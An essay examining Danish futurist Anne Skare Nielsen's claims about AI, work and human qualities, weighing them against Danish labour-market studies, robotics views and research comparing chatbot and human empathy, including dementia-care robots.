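# Anne Skare Nielsen on AI, work, education and human qualities

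## Who Anne Skare Nielsen is and what kind of claims a futurist makes

Anne Skare Nielsen, born in Denmark in 1971, is a futurist and public speaker who advises companies, schools and associations on how to meet technological and social change. The Danish word for futurist is *fremtidsforsker*, literally "future researcher". A futurist in this sense studies changes already under way and describes possible futures so that other people can prepare for them. Nielsen co-founded two consultancies, Future Navigator and Universal Futurist, and is a former member of the Danish Council on Ethics. Artificial intelligence is one of her many subjects, alongside food, climate, education and community life. Judging her claims about AI depends a good deal on identifying which of them are about the future.

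### Career

Nielsen has a degree in biology and political science, according to a 2014 biography from Future Navigator, where she was then a partner. The biography's list of her favourite projects includes work on constructive journalism for the news department of DR, the Danish public broadcaster, keynotes for the research firm Gartner, and work with teachers on the future of the school system. *Speaker, Anne Skare* (2020), a short text for an executive meeting, introduces her as Chief Futurist at Universal Futurist and co-founder of both that firm and Future Navigator. It also mentions her own science programme on national television and her past seat on the Council on Ethics. Neither text gives a founding date for either firm.

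These are sales texts. The 2014 one places Nielsen "in the world's elite" at eight things, including reprogramming your brain. They also share wording. The speaker profile at the Women Economic Forum (WEF) repeats the 2014 text almost line for line, including the ambition to win the Nobel Peace Prize by transforming journalism, politics and education. The three biographies therefore amount to roughly one source, presumably Nielsen or her firm, though there is no particular reason to doubt the plain facts in them.

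Her seat on the Council on Ethics is easier to check, because the authorities publish lists of members. The Council is an independent body that advises parliament, ministers and public authorities and tries to start public debate. It deals mainly with biotechnology, genetics, health care, nature and food, according to the Danish Council on Ethics' *About us*. Its 17 members serve three-year terms and can serve one more. Indenrigs- og Sundhedsministeriet's *Lov om Det Etiske Råd* (2004), the law that governs the Council, requires it to base its work on respect for the integrity and dignity of human beings, including future generations.

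The Council's membership lists only narrow down when Nielsen served. She is not among the 17 members of January 2001 named in a publication on cloning by the Council and Det Dyreetiske Råd (2001), its counterpart for animal ethics. She is also missing from Ministeriet for Sundhed og Forebyggelse's *Medlemmer af Det Etiske Råd pr. 1. januar 2008* (2008) and *Medlemmer af Det Etiske Råd pr. 8. september 2009* (2009), which both list a different Nielsen, Elsebeth Gerner Nielsen. So she served either between the 2001 and 2008 lists, or after September 2009 and before the 2020 biography, which calls her a former member.

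The earlier period seems more likely. In January 2008 the minister filled or renewed 13 of the 17 seats at once, seven of them with new people, according to a press release from Ministeriet for Sundhed og Forebyggelse. A member whose last term expired at the end of 2007 would have left then. A 2011 list at Folketinget, the Danish parliament, does not include Nielsen among the members ministers had appointed by that time. The 2014 biography is also so immodest that it would hardly have left out a seat she held at the time. All of this is inferred from gaps in the record, though, and a list from 2002 to 2007 with her name on it would be stronger evidence.

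The exact years matter less than the field when judging Nielsen's claims about AI. Biology, political science and a seat on a council concerned mostly with medicine and genetics are a respectable background for discussing how societies take up new technology. They give her no special authority on how fast software will take over office tasks or how that will affect wages, so her claims on those subjects need support from other sources. The 2014 biography lists monitoring, big data and predictive analysis under "street smart IT", which is the closest it comes to AI.

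### What a futurist does

The same biography describes the work in two different ways. One is to "predict the future and transform it to a vision" that gets other people excited. The other is to train people in "skills we currently do not have, but cannot do without", which includes asking clients what their future organisation will be happy that the present one invested in.

That question is a small example of what futurists call backcasting, which means starting from a future you want and working backwards to the steps that would lead there. Backcasting doesn't require prediction. A school can ask what its pupils will be glad to have learned without knowing which jobs will exist in twenty years, although a very wrong idea of those jobs would still lead to a bad answer.

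"Predict the future and transform it to a vision" is more awkward, because a prediction is judged by whether it is right, while a vision, meaning a future that a person or organisation wants and tries to bring about, is judged by whether it is desirable and achievable. If a futurist turns a prediction into a vision before presenting it, it becomes unclear what would count as a mistake.

Other futurists are warier of the word "predict". In *Beyond Prediction*, Hernandez (2026) interviews Bertalan Meskó, a physician who directs The Medical Futurist Institute. The interview covers horizon scanning (a systematic search for early signs of change), scenario analysis and backcasting. Its advice to health care leaders is to ask both what will happen and what kind of future they want to build. Sofie Hvitved of the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies takes a similar approach to AI in Farsight's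 *Seven Questions for Two Futurists*. She sees her job as showing people the whole development and its direction, more than the technologies themselves.

Measured against them, the promises in Nielsen's biography go too far. But it also mentions helping people "zoom in on your preferred future", and her WEF profile lists "interactive scenario work" among her specialties. She probably works much as her colleagues do, and the biography probably uses "predict" because the word helps sell her services.

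### Four kinds of statement

The slides from Nielsen's 2024 talk to Danish housing associations, *Hvad siger fremtiden?* ("What does the future say?"), show how she applies these ways of working on stage (Nielsen, 2024). They contain at least four kinds of statements, often within a few lines of each other, and different evidence is relevant to each kind.

Nielsen's line about a huge demand for "repair and crafts" describes a trend, a change that is supposedly happening now and that a futurist expects to continue. Statistics on the turnover of repair shops or applications for craft training could support or contradict it, if they covered enough years to distinguish a lasting rise from a brief one. Her slide cites the clothing company Patagonia, which is a good illustration, but one company cannot show that demand is rising across an economy.

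A few slides later, the refrigerator "could become free", with food delivered by subscription. The Danish word *ku'* ("could") makes this a scenario, a description of a possible future rather than a prediction. Waiting to see what happens can't refute it, but readers can ask whether its parts are consistent, starting with who pays for the refrigerator. On the slide, the refrigerator monitors health, preferences and food waste, so perhaps the seller earns the money back from the data or from a captive customer. The question is then whether households would accept that. A scenario that never happens can still have been useful if it led a housing association to think about who collects data in its tenants' kitchens.

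A scenario with precise numbers is still a scenario. Nielsen also shows an Earth on which all the ice has melted and the sea is 67.5 metres higher. The figure is about right, and a physicist can check it, but it is only how far the sea would rise if all the ice melted. The slide gives no date or likelihood, so a listener could easily mistake it for a forecast.

Nielsen makes an actual forecast in brackets, *Der kommer pant på alt* ("a deposit is coming on everything"), like the refundable one Danes already pay on bottles. She says this will happen, not just that it could, so in principle someone can check it later. But she gives no date, and "everything" can't be literal. A testable version might be that by 2030 Danish law will require a refundable deposit on at least five kinds of goods other than drinks containers. Nielsen did not say that, and it would be unfair to mark her wrong against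 it. As worded, her forecast can come true but can hardly fail, so it is weak evidence of foresight even if deposits do spread.

Nielsen also gives advice. The first of three numbered pieces of advice in the talk is "Meet the world with an open mind." It doesn't describe a future, so no future event can confirm it. Testing it would require comparing people who follow it with similar people who don't, by some measure they themselves care about. Advice can also be good when the forecasts around it are wrong, since an open mind is presumably worth having even if there is never a deposit on furniture.

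Claims can't always be sorted this cleanly, partly because Danish commonly uses the present tense for the future. When Nielsen writes that purchasing associations *får en revolutionær fornyelse*, it can mean that they are getting a revolutionary renewal or that they will get one. The first reading makes the line a trend, which should show up in membership figures today, and the second makes it a forecast, again without a date. The slides use the word "Trend" as a label only once, between the refrigerator passage and this line, and it doesn't fit either of them well.

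This mixing is not a fault in a talk. A speaker has limited time and wants the audience to leave willing to act, which a list of hedged forecasts will not achieve. One of the slides reads "A future you can see yourself in is always more fun", which is a reason to choose a scenario regardless of how probable it is. In its 2014 biography of Nielsen, Future Navigator calls her a "lecturer and provocateur", and a provocation succeeds if it gets people arguing.

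A real example in Nielsen's talk can make the speculation around it seem more credible. Her passage on refrigerators combines one from the appliance maker Haier with a free one that might follow, a deposit on everything, and rewards for good behaviour such as eggs, kitchen roll or the loan of a car. Haier is a real manufacturer, but that supports almost none of the rest. Few lines in the talk are predictions, so it would be unfair to grade the whole talk as a list of them, but it is fair to hold Nielsen to what she says will happen.

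### The written record

Nielsen's readily available written record on AI is thin. It consists of the slides from 2024, the description of a podcast on schools, and the biographies. Two lines of the slides mention AI, one about AI as a friend and one about AI that watches food prices and puts together recipes. Her spoken record must be much larger, since *Speaker, Anne Skare* describes her as frequently active in the media and the WEF profile mentions radio and television. She may therefore have made claims that don't appear in the slides.

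Slides without the speech also leave out the reasons and reservations, and sometimes the point. On one slide, Nielsen asks, "Which came first? The car or the driving licence?" In the speech, she may have argued that rules always come after the technology, so there is no use waiting for them. She could as easily have called for the rules to come sooner. Those are nearly opposite views on how to treat a new technology, and the slide fits both. Elsewhere the words *tysserne* and *tosserne*, roughly "the hushers" and "the crazies", recur with little or no explanation, and it is unclear what Nielsen said "looks like Windows 98".

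*The Future of Work with AI*, published by Future Navigator, which Nielsen co-founded, discusses AI and work at greater length, but it can't fill these gaps because it presents the views of another futurist, Liselotte Lyngsø. Lyngsø sees AI not only as a tool for automating tasks but also as a catalyst for "reconnecting with our humanity" that makes people smarter, better connected and more efficient. Nielsen may well agree, and calling AI a friend loosely suggests a similar view, but her slides don't argue that AI will make people more human at work.

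## AI, jobs and everyday life

BL, the federation of Denmark's non-profit housing associations, hosts Nielsen's 2024 slides on its website, so her audience was presumably people who run these associations or live in their housing. She tells them that they have "always created new playing fields". The keynote consists of slogans, questions, three pieces of advice and a few example companies. It mentions AI and work only in passing, among slides on beer, gardening and local energy.

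### What Nielsen claims

The line on AI reads *AI bliver jeres bedste ven*, "AI will be your best friend". *Jeres* is the plural "your", so Nielsen seems to mean a friend to the people in the room, or to their associations, more than a chatbot companion for someone lonely. Her two examples, the refrigerator and the recipe tool, both concern food, and she illustrates the second with a project called the Inflation Cookbook. By "friend" she seems to mean a helper that saves a household money and trouble. The slides give no figure for how many jobs AI will take over or create.

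Nielsen's lines about work don't mention AI. Next to her line about the demand for repair and crafts, she writes *Gå til håndværk*. This could be career advice ("go into a craft") or just a suggestion to take up a hobby, since Danes also use *gå til* for evening classes and sports. She asks, "What if we have to work until we die?" and adds "But not all the time", which she calls a *pausesamfund*, a society of pauses. She also expects more care to take place locally, under a pun that turns *sygdom* (illness) into *sunddom*, roughly "healthness".

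### The free refrigerator

Nielsen comes closest to depicting daily life with AI in her example of a free refrigerator with monitoring, a link to waste sorting and rewards for good behaviour. She does not say in the slides who owns the refrigerator, who receives its readings or who decides what good behaviour is, although the whole scenario depends on the answers.

In an invented but plausible example, a refrigerator costs 6,000 kroner and lasts ten years, which comes to 50 kroner a month. If the household spends 4,000 kroner a month on food, the supplier can recover the cost of giving the refrigerator away by charging 1.25% more for groceries, which hardly anyone would notice. In return, the supplier gets a customer who has stopped comparing prices and a continuous record of what that customer eats. The household gets convenience, perhaps less waste, and the 50 kroner a month it would have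 spent on a refrigerator. It gives up shopping around and some privacy, and it may have to return the refrigerator if it cancels the subscription.

The deal looks better if the association does the buying. A few thousand households could negotiate the price of food and specify in the contract who may see the data. Nielsen may well have had this version in mind, since her next slides are about purchasing associations and organised associations that start to use their power together. But it would also give a landlord an interest in what tenants eat, and a reward based on a machine's reading of someone's health is harder to defend than a reward for sorting waste.

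Nielsen's former council, the Danish Council on Ethics (Det Etiske Råd), had already considered such machines in *Sociale robotter* (2010), a statement on robots that live among people. It adopted the statement in November 2009, almost certainly after she had left. The Council distinguished facts that any computer can hold, such as addresses and bank details, from information a robot collects by being around its user. To order groceries or contact the pharmacy, a robot has to record its user's habits, and the same ability would let it record toilet visits or the number of guests.

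The Council wanted such robots to have as little access to outside information systems as possible, with strict security for any access they did have, though it admitted that a well-connected robot is far more useful. It also saw grounds for stronger consumer protection, with different levels of security for different kinds of information. For example, the user of a robot that keeps the refrigerator stocked might let it share shopping patterns so that shops could send offers on similar food. Information about things like medicine or reading habits would leave the robot only if the user sent it manually.

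That rule would be hard to apply to Nielsen's refrigerator, because it monitors both food and health. Even without a health sensor, a year of groceries can suggest diabetes, a pregnancy or a drinking problem, so data in the permissive category can reveal information that the strict category protects. Price is another difficulty. The Council pictured a user who decides freely what to share, but where the data helps to pay for the appliance, a household that refuses to share may have to buy its own refrigerator. A sensible minimum would be for a housing association to offer the food subscription on the same terms to tenants who switch the monitoring off.

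### What has happened to Danish jobs

Much of the Danish debate on automation goes back to an estimate from before chatbots. McKinsey's *Automatiseringens effekter på det danske arbejdsmarked* (2017), written for the government's Disruption Council, estimated that existing technology could automate about 40% of all working hours in Denmark, but that more than 70% of activities were automatable in only about 15% of jobs.

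Both figures can be true because automation takes over tasks, and most jobs mix tasks that a machine can do with tasks that it can't. Suppose there are 100 full-time jobs, and a machine could do 80% of the work in 15 of them and 33% in the other 85. It could then do 40% of all the work (12 plus 28 jobs' worth of hours), but 85 of the 100 people would still have most of their work left. McKinsey built its estimate in a similar way, by scoring more than 2,000 activities across about 400 types of job.

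If a machine could do a task, that does not mean a job will be lost, because the firm may not buy the machine, or may use the saved hours to sell more. Morsing (2026) reports in *Vi ved ikke, hvor mange job AI vil koste* that researchers at CAISA, a Danish centre for research on AI in society, still find people reading such figures as predictions of job losses. McKinsey itself expected jobs to move between industries more than disappear, but thought that 250,000 to 300,000 people could find the move hard. It also assumed that machines would not be better than people at every cognitive task by 2035, which looks much less safe now than it did in 2017.

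The best evidence on how chatbots have affected work so far comes from Humlum and Vestergaard's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026). The two economists worked with Statistics Denmark to survey people in 11 occupations that chatbots should affect early, including software developers, office clerks, journalists and teachers. They invited 115,000 workers in each of two rounds, in late 2023 and late 2024. About 25,000 people from 7,000 workplaces completed the second survey, and the economists linked their answers to official monthly records of pay and hours.

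Humlum and Vestergaard compared how much chatbot users' pay had changed since ChatGPT came out in November 2022 with how much non-users' pay had changed in the same occupation. They compared changes rather than pay levels because the two groups already differed before the launch, when users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than similar non-users. The difference in changes was close to zero for both pay and hours, and the estimates rule out average effects above 2% two years after the launch. This held even for people who used chatbots every day or said they saved more than an hour a day.

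The result has been substantially revised once. Fortune (2025) quoted the 2025 version's finding of "no significant impact on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation", and FlowingData (2025) reported that this version ruled out average effects above 1%. The 2026 version has a new title and a looser bound, and it puts more emphasis on how much changed while the averages stayed flat. About 17% of chatbot users in workplaces with active AI initiatives had taken on entirely new tasks, compared with 8% where the employer did nothing. Users were also more likely to have changed occupation. The earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed people, but they were too few to move the average.

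All of this dates from December 2024 or earlier, and both AI and its use have changed a lot since. The share of Danish firms with at least ten employees that use AI rose from 15% in 2023 to 42% in 2025, according to Kjeldsen's *Research Brief*, a summary of research from Aarhus University. *Prompting Change* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) puts the share at 41%, the highest in the EU and double the average.

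Those three economists work at Danmarks Nationalbank, the central bank, which in September 2026 published an analysis of firms that adopt AI. B.T.'s *Analyse* (2026) reports that such firms go on to hire fewer people than comparable firms, most clearly among younger and highly educated staff. The bank saw no sign yet of lower total employment or any effect on wages. Signe Krogstrup, one of its governors, takes this to mean that the people these firms no longer hire find work elsewhere.

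That partly conflicts with Humlum and Vestergaard's findings. They too found that early-career employment had fallen in several exposed occupations, but they didn't attribute the fall to workplaces that encouraged chatbots, which by their calculation could explain at most about 0.14 percentage points of a 0.6-point fall in young workers' share of jobs. The two studies measured different things. The bank looked at firms that use AI of any kind, while Humlum and Vestergaard looked at 11 occupations and asked workers whether their employer encouraged chatbots. The effect may also have been too small to see in 2024. The bank's result is newer and should probably count for more on hiring. The two studies agree on wages.

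Other evidence suggests that young people are harmed most. Kjeldsen describes Swedish research, with data up to February 2026, in which employment fell for young people in occupations very exposed to AI and rose for people over 50. Anna Ilsøe, a sociologist at the University of Copenhagen, expected a similar pattern in University Post's *Study* (2026). She thought Nordic companies would stop hiring and retrain their existing staff, whereas American companies dismiss people. Computerworld's *Nyuddannede softwareudviklere har svært ved at få job* (2026), published in November, describes newly trained software developers who struggle to find work while some other young IT specialists remain in high demand.

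So "your best friend" is a fair description for many people who already have a job. Users in Humlum and Vestergaard's survey reported saving time and doing better work, though almost none thought AI had affected their pay. But AI may be why a graduate looking for a first office job finds none advertised. In a survey covered by B.T.'s *Ekspert er optimistisk trods frygt for AI på arbejdsmarkedet* (2026), Danes were much more inclined to think that AI would benefit companies than that it would benefit employees.

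Nielsen's society of pauses has a precedent, since technology has given Danes more free time before. McKinsey notes that the average working week became nine hours shorter over fifty years, as people took part of their growing wealth as leisure. Chatbots had no similar effect by 2024. Some 85% of users told Humlum and Vestergaard that they spent the saved time on other tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or time off. If Nielsen's pauses come, it will probably be because unions, employers or politicians agree on them. The Swedish figures for people over 50 do fit her idea that working lives will get longer.

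### Is a craft a safe choice?

Nielsen's claim about crafts concerns demand, and her example is Patagonia, so she was probably thinking more of sustainability than of AI. Many people would still take it as advice on what to train for. The newest support for that reading comes from the World Economic Forum (not the Women Economic Forum, which hosts Nielsen's profile). Its latest *Future of Jobs Report* forecasts the largest job growth up to 2032 in construction, care, services and agriculture, according to Bitsch (2026) in *Ny rapport spår mærkbar jobvækst trods kunstig intelligens*. This fits Nielsen's claims about both crafts and local care, although the report relies on the expectations of large companies, which may be wrong.

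There are good technical reasons to think crafts are sheltered for now. McKinsey classed physical work in predictable surroundings as among the easiest to automate, and put work in unpredictable surroundings in a separate category. A factory robot handles the same part in the same place all day, while a plumber who opens a wall in a 1950s flat has to deal with whatever earlier plumbers left there. McKinsey also expected fine motor skills to be the hardest part of a craftsman's job to automate.

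Norbert Krüger, a professor of robotics at the University of Southern Denmark, said much the same in *Are robots stealing our jobs?* (Wittrock, 2025). He sees two great problems in robotics, intelligence and fine motor skills, and tells his son to become a hairdresser if he wants a future-proof job. Krüger's colleague Dylan Cawthorne points out that software can spread much faster than hardware. A new AI model can reach every office in the country in a day, but somebody has to build, buy and maintain each robot.

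Manual trades are only partly protected, however. In the German data that Kjeldsen describes, jobs exposed to AI seldom involve repair and maintenance, but jobs exposed to robots often do. A trade therefore protects workers better against chatbots than against robots. Krüger's first problem, intelligence, is also the one on which AI has advanced fastest, and a robot that can interpret what it sees may need less dexterity than one that can't. AI could also change the trades before robots do. If a phone can diagnose a faulty boiler, the customer still needs a plumber to fix it, but may pay less for the plumber's knowledge. And if enough young people avoid office work and train as electricians, electricians' wages will fall even if no machine can do their work.

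None of these sources says when robots will be able to do an ordinary bathroom renovation. An apprentice who starts in 2027 will qualify around 2031, and a craft looks like a good choice for that decade. Job prospects after that are mostly guesswork, and the apprentice may still need a job in 2080 if Nielsen is right about how long people will work.

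## Curiosity, empathy and cooperation as human strengths

Nielsen's 2024 talk to the housing associations is more about attitudes than occupations. Her three pieces of advice are to meet the world with an open mind, to wake "the empathic rebel" and to create new rules together. These correspond roughly to curiosity, empathy and cooperation, which people often expect to distinguish them from machines.

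### The three pieces of advice

To keep an open mind, Nielsen tells her audience to seek out irritation. Whenever something annoys them, they should answer "interesting" or *nådada* (roughly "well, well") and look for the message hidden in it. She calls this "tourist mode", presumably because tourists enjoy things that would annoy them at home. She writes that the difficulty is balancing between not caring and being at the mercy of your feelings, and adds in brackets that annoying people are usually right.

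That last claim is probably false if "usually" means more than half the time, but the technique doesn't depend on it. Suppose the chair of a housing association gets 20 irritating complaints a year and spends half an hour looking into each, or ten hours in total. If one complaint reveals a leaking pipe before it ruins a ceiling, the chair has spent the time well, even if the other 19 were nonsense. But the chair risks serving whoever complains most.

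Nielsen says less about the empathic rebel. She extends the proverb that it takes a village to raise a child, adding that a child who doesn't feel included will burn the village down to feel its warmth. Shortly afterwards she writes, "It's fine to feel a little criminal", and gives the example of a "gangsta gardener". This is probably Ron Finley, who planted vegetables without permission on a public strip of land outside his house in Los Angeles. An empathic rebel therefore seems to be someone who notices who is left out and breaks a rule for their sake.

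Empathy is not always a good guide to which rules to break. People feel it more readily for those close to them than for strangers, as Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) point out in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*. A tenant who plants beans for the neighbours may not think of the wheelchair user from the next block who needs the path.

Nielsen's third piece of advice is to create the new rules together "so that everyone can win without anyone losing". She wants people to turn frustrations and conflicts into joint projects and to feel that their efforts make a difference. Economists call a change that benefits some people and harms nobody a Pareto improvement. Such changes are sometimes possible, but two neighbours who want the same parking space can't both have it. They may still reach a deal if one would accept a storage room instead, so looking for a wider bargain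 is a sensible first step. The advice would be bad as a strict condition, because anyone who profits from the old rules could veto the new ones.

Nielsen ends the talk with mastering your own life, adding "in fellowship with others" in brackets. She tells people to choose what really concerns them and say "that's none of my business" to the rest. This fits awkwardly with her advice to look for a message in every irritation, though she may mean that people should look first and choose afterwards.

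### Why AI might make these qualities more valuable

Nielsen never gives AI as a reason for any of this on the slides. But a listener who has just heard that AI will be your best friend could easily conclude that, as machines take over more and more tasks, the capacities that stay with people become more valuable, and that people should therefore cultivate them.

Nielsen comes closest to the claim about machines with her recipe tool, though it takes over a household chore more than a job. She clearly endorses the conclusion that people should cultivate such qualities, and she calls both "tourist mode" and mastering your own life an *egenskab* (a quality or trait). The reader has to supply the step in between, that machines will leave these capacities to people and so make them more valuable, though she may well have made the connection aloud.

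A human capacity gains value if the work needs both a machine's contribution and a person's, not merely because machines lack it. When software writes a patient's discharge letter in a minute, the nurse's conversation with the patient becomes the slow and expensive part of the discharge. But someone has to be willing to pay for that conversation, and an influx of displaced office workers could push down nurses' pay, as it could electricians'.

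The claim that some capacities stay with people is ambiguous. It could mean that machines can't do what an empathic person does, which would be false if a good enough machine were built. Or it could mean that people want empathy from a person even when a machine could provide it, much as many people pay to hear a live concert when they own a flawless recording. That preference could last however much machines improve.

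### Can machines do it?

A review for the British government concluded in 2019 that empathy and compassion were essential human skills that AI could not replicate. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) cites that review and collects 15 studies from 2023 and 2024. In most of them, chatbots and doctors, nurses or other staff answered real patients' questions in writing, and raters scored the replies for empathy without knowing their source. The chatbots scored significantly higher in 13 studies, and the other two both concerned dermatology.

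Howcroft and colleagues could pool 13 of their 15 studies, and in these the chatbots scored 0.87 standard deviations higher than the professionals, or about two points on a ten-point scale. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average chatbot reply scored higher than about 80% of the professionals' replies. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a review from July 2026, describes a similar pattern in eight studies. At least two of those are also among Howcroft's 15, so the review adds at most six new studies.

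The evidence is weaker than the size of the gap suggests. Howcroft and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be serious in six studies and moderate in the other nine. Fourteen of the 15 used measures of empathy that the researchers had devised themselves, often a single question, and most raters were not the patients who had asked for help. In the best-known study, the doctors were answering strangers on Reddit for free, and the chatbot's replies were much longer. Length probably explains part of the result. In a study of plastic surgery, ChatGPT's full replies scored higher than the professionals', but its brief replies did not clearly score higher.

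ChatGPT's advantage also depends largely on how skilled the human writers are. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) asked people to imagine painful situations, such as arriving to visit a father who had just died, and showed them replies from a person or from ChatGPT. Participants knew which they were reading. They rated ChatGPT's replies 0.8 to 0.9 points higher on a seven-point scale when the human writers were student assistants. The difference shrank to about 0.2 points when the researchers used human replies selected for their quality, some of them from trained crisis responders.

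It did not disappear, however. The selected replies came from an earlier set of experiments, *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, in which observers also preferred the AI's replies to those of the crisis responders. In Wenger and colleagues' last study, which used situations from the participants' own lives, ChatGPT's replies scored about 0.26 points higher than replies from strangers.

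Festor and colleagues measured different parts of empathy separately. In two experiments, with 641 and 500 participants, they used 50 pieces of relationship advice written by people and 50 by GPT-4, all chosen because earlier readers had found them convincingly human. Participants rated GPT-4 as better at detecting how the other person felt (4.08 against 3.56 on a five-point scale in the first experiment) and more motivated to help. But they did not rate it higher on sharing the other person's emotions.

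Whether any of this counts as empathy depends on the definition. If empathy requires feeling something, a high score for wording can't show that a chatbot has it. But health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, according to *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, the plan for a review published in May 2026. By that definition, chatbots plausibly have empathy.

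The claim that machines can't do empathy therefore already looks false for short written replies to strangers, which is the easiest case for a chatbot. The models tested are old by now, and newer ones probably write at least as well. The experiments don't cover a friend who has known you for twenty years, someone who sits with you in silence, or Nielsen's empathic rebel, who has to do something about the problem and perhaps get into trouble for it.

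### Do people want it from a person?

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants, who described an emotional situation of their own and received a reply. AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that theirs came from a person and others that it came from AI. Those who believed a person had written the reply found it more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading it. The effect came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feeling and care.

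Both effects appear in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, which varied the true author and the supposed author separately. Chatbot replies averaged 3.25 for empathy, compared with 2.60 for physicians' replies. Participants also gave higher scores to replies they believed a physician had written. The highest scores went to chatbot replies attributed to a physician.

Festor and colleagues found a weaker effect. In their first experiment the label made no significant difference. GPT-4's advice, labelled as AI, scored 3.91 for overall quality, and human advice labelled as human scored 3.64. But the analysis excluded 288 of the original 931 participants because they couldn't correctly recall what the researchers had told them about the author. The second experiment repeated the label on every page, and the AI label lowered the overall score by about 0.3 points and also lowered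 the score for shared emotion. GPT-4's advantage in overall quality was about 0.6 points, so the label removed roughly half of it.

The label effect is probably real, and probably stronger when people seek comfort for themselves, as in Rubin and colleagues' studies, than when they judge advice to an imaginary friend. The two teams also measured empathy differently, which may explain part of their disagreement.

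People's choices may matter more than their ratings. In Wenger and colleagues' four studies, participants chose a human reply between 57% and 62% of the time, although they rated the AI replies higher. Rubin and colleagues' participants were willing to wait longer for a human reply when they could have an AI reply at once. This preference is real but modest. People with no preference would choose a human half the time, and in two of Wenger and colleagues' studies about a quarter of participants chose AI in most rounds. Participants also paid nothing for a human reply, whereas a psychologist charges by the hour.

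One explanation is that empathy takes a person effort, and the effort signals that the recipient matters. Wenger and colleagues found some support for this, since replies that seemed to have taken more effort made people feel more heard. Oddly, though, participants thought the AI had made more effort. Another explanation is that people want someone to care about them, regardless of the words used. In the interview study *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), most participants said the main difference between human and AI empathy was that humans can resonate with someone and care about them. One participant described "faking yourself" into believing that the chatbot has empathy because that is more comforting.

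The preference may also fade. Festor and colleagues suggest that people may have become used to friendly AI text, which would explain why the label mattered less in their experiments. But people can lose the benefit of a human author without talking to a chatbot. In Rubin and colleagues' studies, participants who suspected that AI had helped with a supposedly human reply found it less empathic. Howcroft and colleagues cite a report that a fifth of British general practitioners use generative AI for tasks such as letters to patients. If patients suspect this, they may find a letter less comforting even if it is better worded.

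All these experiments treat empathy as something one person receives from another. But with curiosity and cooperation, as Nielsen describes them, people get part of the benefit only by doing the work themselves, however good the machine is. An AI system could read the chair's 20 complaints and find the leaking pipe, but the chair would not become more open-minded. It could also draft house rules in seconds, but tenants who had no part in making them would have less reason to follow them.

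Another reason to cultivate these qualities is that people may lose them if they stop practising. Many of the experts Anderson and Rainie (2025) consulted for *Being Human in 2035* worried that AI would affect empathy, complex thinking and the ability to act independently, while some were hopeful about curiosity and creativity. These are opinions, not measurements, but the worry doesn't depend on machines being bad at anything.

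### Care for people with dementia

Dementia care is a hard test for the idea that people want empathy from a person, because someone with severe dementia may not know they are dealing with a machine. The Danish Council on Ethics discussed such care in its statement on social robots. The statement's main example is Paro, a robot seal that some Danish nursing homes introduced from 2007. Paro squeaks as if pleased or displeased when people touch it or talk to it, and it can calm some residents with dementia. They can also stroke it for as long as they need, which no person or pet will allow.

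Det Etiske Råd did not think the pretence was necessarily wrong, provided the robot seal did the resident good. But it wanted staff to keep checking whether the seal harmed the resident's dignity, for instance because other people started to treat the resident like a child. This can be a problem even if the resident is happy with the seal.

*Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, a philosophical article that defends the possibility of valuable AI empathy, makes a similar point. It argues that a parent's empathy for a child keeps its value even if the child doesn't recognise it as genuine, and uses this example against the view that AI empathy is worthless because people distrust it. By the same reasoning, a resident's acceptance of a robot as a companion doesn't show that the robot is as good as a visitor.

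The Council supported robots as a supplement to human care but insisted that they never replace human contact. It also favoured technology that takes over parts of washing and other bodily care, which can embarrass residents and strain carers' backs. Ideally, staff would then have more time for tenderness, touch, company and conversation. But the Council noted that such closeness often arises because somebody needs help to wash or get around, so a machine that takes over the chore may also remove that occasion for closeness.

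Tight budgets make this harder. Suppose a nursing home has 12 residents, and staff spend 30 minutes a day helping each of them wash. If a machine does 20 minutes of that work for each resident, it frees four hours of staff time a day. Each resident still gets 30 minutes of human contact if staff spend those hours talking to residents, but only ten if the municipality uses them to balance its budget. Contact can fall this way without anyone deciding to replace people with machines. The Council considered this an obvious risk when money is tight or there are too few carers, and noted that it need not involve ill will.

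Paro itself may be less of a threat. In the Danish trials, residents with dementia mostly stayed interested in it only if staff helped them, so it saved little labour. A talking robot that could hold a resident's attention by itself would be more useful, but also more tempting as a substitute for human care. Warm wording would not make it an adequate one. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication*, a November 2026 article, distinguishes appropriate language from accountable care and argues that a responsible professional must remain identifiable when advice requires clinical judgement.

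So residents can value human contact as much as before while the budget for it shrinks. The Council's answer was to strengthen professional standards, to leave the choice between human and mechanical help largely to the person who needs it, and to include people who need care in the forum that decides whether to introduce robots. This resembles Nielsen's advice to create the new rules together. But a resident with severe dementia needs someone else to speak for them in that forum, and when the municipality has to save money, any rule may leave someone worse off.

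## Advice to schools, companies and associations

Nielsen was already giving advice about schools in 2014, long before chatbots. *Er du omstillingsparat?* ("Are you ready for change?") (Løntoft, 2015) reprints her remark to the magazine *Skolebørn* that year that a job is "no longer something you get" but something you create yourself. She said young people can't count on a permanent post and will work as interns, freelancers and project staff, and then perhaps start a company. They should therefore leave the *folkeskole*, Denmark's public primary and lower secondary school, unafraid of life and robust enough to "take a few beatings".

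The first half of this remark is a forecast that could be checked against figures on fixed-term contracts and self-employment among young Danes. The advice doesn't depend much on the forecast, because a graduate who applies for 80 permanent posts before getting one needs robustness as much as a freelancer does. But it's unclear from the remark how a school would teach robustness. One teacher might mark harder, while another might do nearly the opposite and give students more chances to fail without being marked.

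### The podcast on schools

Nielsen discussed schools at greater length in a 33-minute interview at Danmarks Læringsfestival, an education conference, which became Didaktor's podcast episode *Fremtiden og skolen med Anne Skare Nielsen*. According to the episode's description, today's pupils will not grow up in a world like the one their teachers knew, and future workplaces will look for other competences, so schools and subjects may need a completely different design.

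That is the host's cautious framing, which uses "perhaps" twice in a few lines. The description includes none of Nielsen's answers, so it would be wrong to credit her with a call to redesign the school subjects. She may have agreed with the host or disputed the premise.

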